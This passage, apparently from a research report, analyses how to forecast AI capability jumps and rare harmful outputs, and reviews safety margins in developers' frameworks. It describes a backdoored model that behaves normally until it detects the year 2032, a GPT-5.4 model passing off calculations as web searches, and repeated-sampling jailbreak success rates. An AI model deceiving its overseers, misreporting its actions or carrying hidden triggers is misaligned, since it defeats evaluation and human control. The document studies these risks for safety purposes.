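Several of the jumps also came with a change in the rate of progress, which a distribution of jump sizes leaves out. The maximum temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.41 degrees a year until 1987, when it jumped by the equivalent of 140 years of progress at that rate. It then rose by 5.7 degrees a year.

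### Fitting a tail to AI releases

The alternative is to use AI's own record. Take the gain from each release to the next, keep those above a threshold u, and fit the generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses. If such gains occur at random at a rate of λ a year, the probability that at least one gain in a year exceeds u + y is

1 − exp{−λ(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)}.

As an illustration, if u is 3 points on the capabilities index, σ is 2 points and λ is one a year, what is the chance of a 13-point gain from a single release?

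| Tail index ξ | Annual chance of a gain above 13 points |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | None (no gain can exceed 7 points) |
| 0 | 1 in 150 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 13 |

In large samples, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of gains above the threshold. If the threshold is set to keep the top quarter of gains, forty releases give a k of ten. If the true ξ is zero, the standard error is then 0.32 and a 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.6, which includes the ξ in every row of the table. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take 100 large gains, or 400 releases at the same threshold.

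The estimate is even less certain because the gains are not independent. One advance, such as training models to reason, raises the scores of many releases at several companies, and successive models often share a pretraining run. If the ten large gains came from three advances, the standard error would be nearer 0.6. Noise in the scores also distorts the gains. When each score has an error of 1.5 points, the difference between two has an error of 2.1, and one score that is too high creates a large gain followed by a small one. Keeping only record-setting models removes the drops in score that would reveal this noise.

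A deeper objection is that the largest jumps may have a different cause from the small ones. Runchey, in *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, takes this idea from the physicist Didier Sornette, who calls such events dragon-kings. If they exist in AI, data from even 400 ordinary releases would not help predict them. Sornette instead looks for warning signs beforehand by fitting a curve with seven parameters, but Runchey concedes that METR's series is too short to estimate them.

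Some past jumps followed visible progress in another quantity. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was a large jump in crossing speed. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years but had lacked the range. Anyone who tracked their range as well as their speed could have seen the jump coming, but a distribution fitted to earlier gains in the speed of ships would have given it almost no probability.

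## Rare failures: forecasting the worst of many queries

Developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries before release, and users may send it billions. Suppose one query in 50,000 produces a harmful answer. A test of 1,000 queries has a 2% chance of showing at least one failure, while 100,000 queries have an 86% chance. If none of the 1,000 test queries fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still about 3 in 1,000, equivalent to about 300 failures in 100,000 queries.

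Larger tests can detect rarer failures, but they still miss some. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company replays recent ChatGPT conversations with a new model writing the last reply, then counts how often that reply is unacceptable. The experiments covered about 1.3 million conversations, but OpenAI did not expect them to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a run of one million.

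Even for more common failures, a few forecasts missed by far more than the rest. OpenAI's median error was a factor of 1.5, but *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of a factor of 21, the largest for the company's GPT-5.4 model. OpenAI predicted that the model would pass off a calculation as a web search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. If errors were lognormal with a median factor of 1.5, a 21-fold error would be five standard deviations out and would occur about once in 2.5 million forecasts, yet the study compared only 60. A heavier tail would have allowed for the outlier, but most of the error came from differences between the test environment and the live service. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold, which is unremarkable.

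### From pass or fail to a probability

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to forecast failures that have not yet appeared in testing. A language model samples its answers at random, so it can refuse a query hundreds of times and then give a harmful answer. The elicitation probability p of a query is the probability that one sampled answer shows the behaviour in question. A single answer either passes or fails, but p is continuous, so one query can have a measurably higher chance of failure than another even if neither has failed yet. Measuring p can therefore give warning before a failure occurs.

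Jones and colleagues convert p to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. Halving −log p adds 0.69 to the score, so a rise in p from 1% to 10% counts as much as one from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰. The score has no upper or lower limit, so any forecast of it converts back to a valid probability.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that, for the highest scores,

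log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. In other words, the scores have an exponential tail, which is the case ξ = 0 of the generalized Pareto distribution. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores in the test, estimate S for each one from its rank, and find a and b by least squares.

Now let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so

−log n = a·Q(n) + b

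Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The corresponding probability is p = exp(−e^(−Q(n))). The paper's printed formula has log n − b instead of log n + b, apparently a sign error, since it does not follow from the line before it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula with the plus sign.

Extreme-value theory does not by itself justify a straight line, because it also permits values of ξ above or below zero. Jones and colleagues argue from an analogy with pretraining. A model's loss is an average of −log p and falls roughly as a power law in computing power, and looking through more queries for the riskiest one resembles spending more computing power on optimisation. Combining the formulas above gives

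−log p = e^(b/a)·n^(1/a),

which is also a power law. The analogy is suggestive, but the case for the method rests mainly on how well it forecasts.

### A worked forecast

Suppose a test gives a = −2 and b = −7.605. For 100 queries, log n is 4.605, so Q = −(4.605 − 7.605)/(−2) = −1.5 and p = exp(−e^1.5), or about 1.1%. The formula with the wrong sign would give 99.8%. For n queries, −log p is 44.8/√n, so a hundredfold increase in queries divides −log p by ten.

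The middle column of the table gives the forecast for the worst query. The other columns use generalized Pareto tails that match the straight line in level and slope at the 1-in-100 point but have a different tail index ξ.

| Number of queries | ξ = −1/4 | ξ = 0 (straight line) | ξ = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 24% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 64% | 94% |
| 100,000 | 42% | 87% | 99.96% |

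If ξ were −1/4, no query would have a p above 55%, but if it were 1/4, the worst of 100,000 queries would produce the behaviour almost every time. Ten scores are too few to distinguish these cases, since the standard error of an estimated ξ would be about 0.3. Jones and colleagues in effect fix ξ at zero, which makes the forecast steadier but leaves the assumption untested. They suggest checking the fit for each forecast as a next step.

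The same line answers two related questions. One is how common the dangerous queries are. In the example, p exceeds 50% for about one query in 4,200. The other is the chance of at least one failure when every query draws a single answer, which is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)⋯(1 − pₙ).

If the line held for all queries, the average p would be about 0.1%, and the riskiest 1% of queries would account for 94% of that. The chance of at least one failure would then be about 10% in 100 queries and 63% in 1,000. Jones and colleagues found that this combined risk can be high even when no single query has a high p.

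### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 kinds of harmful information. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared the straight line's forecasts with those of a Gaussian fitted to all the scores in the test, which treats −log p as lognormal.

| Measure | Straight line, ten highest scores | Lognormal, all scores |
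|---|---|---|
| Worst query: mean log error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst query: forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Share of queries above a set p: mean log error, tests of 1,000 | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure: mean log error, tests of 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so 1.7 means a factor of about 50 and 2.4 a factor of about 250. Both models have thin tails on this scale, so the smaller error does not show that the scores are heavy-tailed. The Gaussian has the thinner tail, and ordinary queries determine the Gaussian's width. Its error for the share of dangerous queries grew from 3.31 to 4.04 as the tests grew from 100 queries to 1,000. Larger tests should have reduced the error if the only problem had been a lack of data.

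Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. An exact Q(n) would be below the worst of n queries about 63% of the time, because the chance that at least one query exceeds it is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. Jones and colleagues instead say that an unbiased method should underestimate half the time. The straight line underestimates only 34% of the time, so it is clearly biased towards overestimates.

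Accuracy was also uneven. The straight line came within a factor of ten in 72% of forecasts. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the mean log error of 1.7, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Many of those misses would hardly matter in practice, because the probabilities spanned dozens of powers of ten and the average absolute errors were all below 0.02.

Measuring p properly requires many sampled answers per query, so in most of these experiments Jones and colleagues instead computed the probability of one fixed answer. In a smaller check on 10,000 queries, they sampled 100 or 500 answers per query and counted those with a relevant keyword. The mean log error for the worst query was only 0.17, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether its p would exceed 50%.

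They also tested queries without an attacker. They gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a business assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned action. The average error in forecasting the highest probability of choosing that option was 0.05 with the straight line and 0.12 with the lognormal. When they averaged over several questions, the two methods did about equally well, so fitting only the tail is not always better.

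None of these forecasts went beyond a thousandfold increase in queries, and the test queries always came from the same distribution as the later ones. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would extend the line by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far.

### Apparent heavy tails in toxicity scores

Estimating ξ instead of fixing it takes far more than ten scores. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, gives a lower bound on the data needed to tell two models' tails apart. Each model needs at least

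n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²(1 + ξ)²/(Δξ)²

scores above the threshold, where Δξ is the difference in tail index. For a 5% rate of false positives, z₁ is 1.96, and for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, z₂ is 0.84.

| Difference in ξ | Scores above the threshold, per model | Prompts per model, if the top 5% count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 |
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 |

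These figures assume that ξ is near zero. Comparing one model with a fixed ξ of zero takes half as many scores, but by the same approximation, ten scores would be enough to reliably detect only a departure from zero of about 0.9 or more.

Zhou then asked whether evaluators can learn anything from ξ that they can't learn from two simpler figures, the mean score and the average of the worst tenth. Four open models each completed 30,000 prompts, and a classifier rated every completion for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. Three results initially looked like discoveries but failed closer checks.

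In a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition, adding random noise to a model's input seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97, and a goodness-of-fit test did not reject the fit. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, so the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009. The pilot had only 100 scores above the threshold in each condition, so the standard error of the difference was about 0.26, and a difference of 0.28 could easily have arisen by chance.

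The scale of the scores caused another problem. In the top 5% of raw toxicity scores, all four models seemed to have very heavy tails, with ξ between about 0.9 and 1.2. When Zhou converted the scores to logits and used the top 1%, ξ fell to between −0.18 and zero. Zhou attributes this to the classifier's upper limit, since very different toxic texts all score just below 1. The raw scale probably also contributed, because most scores were far below 1, where an exponential tail in logits is roughly a power-law tail in raw scores. For Mistral-Nemo, ξ was 1.21 for the top 5% of raw scores, −1.01 for the top 1% of raw scores and −0.18 for the top 1% of logits.

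The last false result came from trying several thresholds. At one of the five thresholds, two models' estimates of ξ differed by 0.139, and their 95% intervals did not overlap. But one model's estimate varied across thresholds with a standard deviation of 0.168, so anyone who tried enough thresholds could expect to find such a gap by chance.

To guard against these errors, Zhou proposes five checks that two models must pass before anyone compares their tail indices.

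| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Equal means | The 95% interval for the difference is within ±0.10 on the logit scale |
| Equal severity in the worst tenth | The 95% interval for the difference in averages is within ±0.20 |
| Sample size | Each model has at least 500 scores above the threshold |
| Goodness of fit | An Anderson–Darling test does not reject the generalized Pareto distribution |
| Stability | ξ changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves two percentage points either way |

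Even then, a difference counts only if it exceeds 0.10 and the intervals for ξ do not overlap. Analysts should fix all these rules before seeing the data.

None of the six pairs of models met every requirement. Only one pair had similar enough means and worst tenths for a comparison, and its difference of 0.095 was just below the minimum. This is weak evidence that the two tails are alike, because the final comparison used only the top 1% of 30,000 scores, or about 300 per model. That is below Zhou's own minimum of 500, and by the bound, a sample of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 or more. The study covers one set of prompts, and Zhou has not yet shown that a real difference in data from language models would pass the checks. The study makes a much stronger case that a large ξ from a few hundred raw scores is not evidence of a heavy tail.

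The result is mildly reassuring for the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, because the logit and ψ are almost the same for probabilities near 1, and Zhou found a ξ close to zero on the logit scale for most of the models. The support is indirect, though, because the scores Zhou analysed measure the toxicity of single completions, whereas p is the probability that a query elicits a given behaviour.

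### Measuring the tail for a single query

A forecast based on the highest values of p needs those values to be accurate. If p is 1 in 10,000, 10,000 sampled answers contain one failure on average, and often none. Computing the probability of a fixed answer takes much less compute than sampling, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same information.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. With k sampled answers, the estimate is

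p ≈ (1/k)·Σ h(x)·P(x)/R(x),

where h(x) is 1 if a judge rates answer x harmful and 0 otherwise, P(x) is its probability under the original model and R(x) its probability under the altered copy. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely under the copy therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a p of about 1 in 10,000.

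Repeated sampling can reveal harmful responses that don't appear in a model's most likely answer. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests without trying to bypass the models' safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of the requests. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 63.9%, so a test using only the most likely answer would have rated the two models as equally safe.

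Some of these failures may be errors by the judge, which was itself a language model. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, then 63% of safe requests will appear to fail at least once in 10,000 samples. Measuring rarer behaviours therefore requires a judge with a lower error rate.

Rewording a request often changed p by several orders of magnitude, even when the meaning stayed the same. In one case, the estimate went from about one in a million to 19%. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from users who phrase the same request differently, and a test set needs many wordings to represent them. Angell and colleagues used 25 rewordings of each request to forecast the worst p among unseen queries, and the forecasts agreed well with the results. The test was fairly easy, since they split the rewordings at random and most of the unseen queries were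 therefore variants of requests in the test set. There were also only 2.3 times as many unseen queries as test queries.

Other methods break a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of one in a million can be split into six stages, each passed by one in ten of the cases that reach it. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied this idea to the internal activations of small models, for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this approach usually did better than the strongest earlier method. When they penalised underestimates much more, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate. The choice of method therefore depends partly on how much worse it is to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm.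 Methods that search for triggering inputs often found none and estimated the probability as zero.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar chain to models without access to their internals. It estimates how often prompts draw extremely long or repetitive answers, using as few as 200 evaluations. The prompts came from an artificial distribution defined by another model, and changing that model changed the estimated probabilities substantially. The results can rank models under the same conditions, but they do not estimate how often real users will see the behaviour.

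### Queries that the test set lacks

Better estimates of p don't help if the test set leaves out the most dangerous kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum divide the error of the straight-line forecast into parts, which helps explain when the forecast is too high or too low.

Part of the error comes from chance variation in the ten highest scores. When S is estimated from ranks in the usual way, this noise makes the forecast too high on average, which fits the low rate of underestimates that Jones and colleagues found. A curved tail adds a separate error, making the forecast too high if the tail falls faster than an exponential, as a Gaussian's does, and too low if it falls more slowly. Because the Gaussian also has a limiting ξ of zero, that condition alone is not enough for the method to work.

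If a test set lacks some kind of query, the omission can only lower the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example around a model instructed to keep a password secret. Most prompts were moderately good at extracting it, and 0.32% were much better. A test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of the better ones, in which case the forecast line describes only the ordinary prompts. A deployment of 891 prompts usually contains at least one of the better ones.

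The same kind of error appeared with real users' prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from a public collection of chats and scored each by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models they tried, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In the experiments of Jones and colleagues, forecasts tended to be too high, but all the queries on a topic came from one prompt to another model. Such queries are probably more uniform than those from real users, so the earlier results may overstate how safe the method is in practice.

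*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a more extreme case, in which a deceptive model behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Ordinary queries before then would all have a p near zero, and no curve fitted to their scores would predict the change. Hilton argues that examining a model's internals is more promising for such failures than looking only at its answers.

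### Training models to fail predictably

If common queries carry little information about rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only common queries can succeed. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead. They repeatedly split a large set of training queries at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They fit the line to the test set, compare its forecasts with the highest scores in the deployment, and train the model to reduce

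Σ wⱼ(forecastⱼ − actualⱼ)²,

where j is a score's rank in the deployment and the weights wⱼ give each tenfold increase in queries equal importance.

Training can also make a model's failures easier to forecast by making them more likely. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained only to reduce this forecast error, with a fixed split, the squared error on new passwords fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore blocks any part of an update that would directly raise a query's risk score. It also penalises changes to the model's normal behaviour.

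With these safeguards, training reduced the squared error in the password example by a factor of about 60, so the typical error fell by a factor of nearly 8. Training the model only to leak less reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. In a second test, where an agent had to cross a grid with occasional traps, the new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, no better than the factor of 15 from ordinary training for a higher return. The new method did better only after a further correction to both sets of forecasts, when the factors were 52 for the new method and 26 for ordinary training.

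Schwarzer and Niekum designed both tests so that the original forecast would usually fail, which left much room for improvement. On the real toxic prompts, a version that changed the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. In earlier attempts on these prompts, the model's replies had collapsed because the penalty meant to preserve them applied at the wrong point.

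Training against a risk score can also make the score less meaningful. The password score covered only the first token of the reply, so a model could have lowered it by leaking the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from each of several versions of a model with 4 billion parameters. The original leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained version in none, which is good evidence that the trained version did not evade the score in this way. However, the models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the new queries were of the same kinds as those in training. The method has not been shown to make an unfamiliar kind of failure predictable.

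### Repeated attempts and a tail of hard problems

Use can grow because people send more distinct queries or because they repeat the same ones. When they repeat queries, the lowest values of p matter most. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, study a pattern that earlier researchers had found both in mathematics problems and in attempts to get around models' safeguards. When a model makes k attempts at every problem and one success is enough, the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power law, k^(−b).

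If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that the failure rate on individual problems follows this exponential.

The power law comes from averaging over problems of different difficulty. Suppose that p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is

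∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1),

or about 9% after 10 attempts, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. If every problem instead had a p of one half, 100 attempts would leave fewer than one in 10³⁰ unsolved. In the mixed set, the easy problems drop out quickly and the remaining failures come from ever harder ones.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b − 1). The heavy tail is easiest to see in 1/p, the average number of attempts a problem needs. The share of problems for which 1/p exceeds x falls as x^(−b), so the tail index is 1/b. When b is 1 or less, the mean number of attempts over all problems is infinite, even though every problem is eventually solved.

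Llama 3 8B, an exception to the power law, supports this explanation. In earlier tests of its safeguards, attackers' success rose faster than any power law allows. Schaeffer and colleagues found that all 159 prompts had succeeded against it within the permitted number of attempts. Its distribution had no tail of very resistant prompts, so attackers' success did not follow a power law.

This also suggests a better way to forecast than the usual method, which fits a straight line to the average success rate on logarithmic axes. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a distribution to the values of p and calculate the average from it. On simulated data with a known exponent, their relative error was about ten times smaller.

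The fitted distribution still has to fill in values of p too small to measure. Suppose 20 of 128 problems show no success in 10,000 attempts. These data can't reliably distinguish a problem with a p of 1 in 100,000 from one the model can never solve. But the average success rate keeps rising with more attempts if the 20 problems are merely hard, and levels off at 84% if they are all impossible.

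## Capability thresholds and safety margins

AI developers have promised to add safeguards before their models can do certain dangerous things, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon. A capability threshold is the level of capability, or the rate of progress, at which further safeguards are due. Because developers test models only at intervals, a model can cross a threshold between tests. To prevent this, developers need a safety margin, a gap between measured capability and the threshold that is large enough to allow for error and for progress before the next test. Setting the margin requires a forecast, so a wrong assumption about the tail or the trend makes the margin too large or too small.

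### Intervals in the first frameworks

The first frameworks measured the intervals between tests partly in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning. Anthropic's first policy, of 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase and at least every three months. It also set a buffer of a sixfold increase between the warning level and the threshold itself.

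Anthropic's sixfold buffer in effective compute was meant to cover growth between tests. A model that falls just short of the alarm in one test can gain at most a factor of four before the next, which leaves it at least a factor of 1.5 below the threshold. This works only if capability rises smoothly with effective compute. A sharp break of the kind Caballero and colleagues studied could lie anywhere within the buffer, and tests run below the break would give almost no warning.

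Evaluation intervals set in months also assume that progress keeps a steady pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example of ordinary progress in which compute and efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold in a year and threefold in six months. If the rate of progress doubles, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year and ninefold in six months, exceeding a sixfold buffer. An interval defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute would automatically shorten from 7.6 months to 3.8, as long as the developer noticed that its methods were improving faster.

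In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests for improvements made after training from three months to six, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to develop better tests. It also replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change the results. The company said the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the right buffer with confidence. That reason was fair, but the change left the size of the margin to judgment.

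### Margins in later frameworks

By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic replaced that system in February 2026. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy tied each capability level to safeguards that would keep risk acceptable, and included a commitment to pause. The new policy relies mainly on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months.

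Anthropic's Risk Reports may describe its models as they stood up to 30 days before publication, so the latest public assessment can be about seven months out of date just before the next report appears. In that time, effective compute rises by a factor of 3.6 if it grows ninefold a year, and by a factor of 13 if it grows 81-fold. Anthropic partly covers this gap with extra analyses, for example within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

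Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 uses early-warning tests with an alert threshold, meant to flag when a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. This threshold serves as a safety margin, though the framework doesn't call it one or give a formula for its size. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 ties testing to new frontier models and other significant changes. One of its signs of dangerous self-improvement is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, so a rule triggered only by this sign has no safety margin.

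The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to include a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for capability gains after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that fail. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached, and they may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. The code doesn't prescribe the margin's width or how to calculate it, so a company could comply with a Gaussian margin around a single trend. But it lists the past accuracy of similar assessments as something to consider, which would lead a careful company to check how far off its earlier forecasts were.

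An assessment can also build in a margin by covering models that don't exist yet. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reports that Anthropic applied its conclusions about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to future models within a stated scope. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), METR's evaluation of GPT-5 also considered whether "near-future models" posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. Such a conclusion saves repeated testing while progress is gradual, but after a jump the next model may be too different from the assessed ones for the conclusion to apply.

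Laws often use training compute as a threshold because developers can calculate it before training starts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ to define a frontier model. A fixed threshold works only if the relationship between compute and capability is stable. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, after two years about 10²⁴ operations achieve what once took 10²⁵. By Sam McCandlish's figures, a rule for individual models above 10²⁶ would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026. Compute is still useful for deciding which models to test, but it is a poor substitute for testing them.

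### How wide a margin has to be

Suppose a developer expects capability to rise by μ before the next test, with a standard deviation of σ for unevenness in progress and error in measurement together. It raises the alarm when a model comes within

μ + kσ

of the threshold. The margin is at its most stretched when a model stops just short of the alarm, and a breach occurs if that model's successor crosses the threshold before the next test. With k = 3 and Gaussian errors, the probability is 0.13%. If the errors instead follow a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same variance, the probability of exceeding k standard deviations is

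(1/π)·[arctan(1/k) − k/(1 + k²)],

which is 0.69% for k = 3.

| Margin above expected progress | Gaussian: 1 interval | Gaussian: 20 intervals | Student-t: 1 interval | Student-t: 20 intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | 2.7% | 0.69% | 13% |
| 5.3 standard deviations | 1 in 17 million | 1 in 860,000 | 0.14% | 2.7% |

Twenty intervals could come from ten years of half-yearly tests for one threshold, or from two years of tests for five thresholds if their errors are independent. If the errors follow a Student-t distribution, a developer needs a margin of about 5.3 standard deviations to achieve the breach rate calculated under the Gaussian assumption. The developer's own records are too short to determine which distribution applies.

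These totals assume that every interval begins with a model just short of the alarm. Most don't, so the true totals would be lower, but the ratio between the two columns is still a fair guide to the effect of the tail assumption, which changes the breach rate by a factor of five.

### A trend break between two tests

An undetected trend break has a much larger effect on the same margin. If growth is 14 points a year, close to Anthropic's old trend on its capability index, and σ is 1.5 points, then with half-yearly tests the expected progress is 7 points and the margin is 7 + 4.5 = 11.5 points. If growth doubles just after a test, the successor's expected score is 14 points higher, and the probability of a breach rises from 0.13% to 95%. With Student-t errors it is 97%, so the shape of the tail hardly matters once the trend has broken.

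If errors are Gaussian, the probability of a breach after a doubling is Φ(μ/σ − 3), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. In the table, σ is fixed at 1.5 points and the time between tests varies.

| Time between tests | Expected progress | Margin | Breach if growth doubles at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 14 points | 18.5 points | Almost certain |
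| 6 months | 7 points | 11.5 points | 95% |
| 3 months | 3.5 points | 8 points | 25% |
| 1 month | 1.2 points | 5.7 points | 1.3% |

The more regular a developer's past progress, the smaller σ is, so the formula gives a narrower margin and less protection when the trend breaks. A developer that sets k from the residuals alone does not account for such breaks, because the residuals contain no information about them.

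A break can also begin partway through an interval. With the hazard of 0.25 doublings a year from the earlier regime-switching example, the chance that one begins within six months is 12%. Averaged over all starting times, a doubling leads to a breach 36% of the time, so the total breach probability is about 4.4% per interval, over thirty times the Gaussian figure and six times the Student-t one. Widening the margin to 5.3 standard deviations reduces the total probability to 0.4%, so a margin chosen for heavy tails gives some protection against breaks. But if growth doubles just after a test, even the wider margin fails about a quarter of the time.

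These conclusions depend on a hazard rate estimated from one or two past breaks. If the rate were 0.006 a year, the low end of the range given earlier, breaks would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the breach probability, and the tail would matter more than the trend.

### Anthropic's threshold for doubled progress

One of Anthropic's thresholds is itself a trend break. In the July 2026 policy, the threshold for automated research and development can be met in two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, with several conditions:

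- Anthropic must "observe or expect" capabilities to improve twice as fast as at baseline.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to factors such as more staff or compute.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

Under the policy, the rate has to double, but AI's role in the doubling only has to be plausible. The policy also specifies that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough.

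The baseline is harder to determine. Progress has to be twice as fast as the rate Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it observed without such contributions over at least three model generations. The first rate is hypothetical, so nobody can measure it. The second depends on which models the analyst includes. On AECI, the earlier growth rate was 13.6 or 15.5 points a year, depending on the breakpoint, so doubling it gives 27.2 or 31. The line through the Mythos models rises 27 to 29 points a year, which is about enough to meet the lower threshold but not the higher one.

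Using the fastest earlier rate as the baseline guards against mistaking a recovery from a slow period for an acceleration. It also biases the baseline upward, because the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose growth was really 14 points a year in each of three earlier periods, and each estimate has a standard error of 2 points. The highest of the three estimates will average 15.7, so a true doubling to 28 points will look like only a 1.8-fold increase. Comparing more periods increases this bias and delays the alarm further.

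In July Anthropic also decided that the threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research while other factors slow it down, leaving overall progress constant. Its reason is that the same balance might continue. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems ever faster, but admits that this has been hard to define in practice.

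There is a risk that developers will repeatedly redefine any threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects them to modify a threshold, or find another way around it, if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July. But the July change made it harder to meet, and the company still declared it met four months later, which is some evidence against the suspicion that the revisions were meant to avoid that outcome.

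### Has Anthropic crossed it?

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which covered models as of 15 July, concluded that the company had not reached the threshold, though SiliconANGLE quotes Anthropic as "less confident in this assessment" than before. METR then reviewed the section on automated research with access to a private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

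*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the public version put the acceleration below a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from the private report's figures. On a baseline of 13.6 points a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is 0.4 points a year, far less than the error in a single score. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the view that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July, but no available measurement could have settled the disagreement. A rule with a margin would have treated 1.97 and 2 alike.

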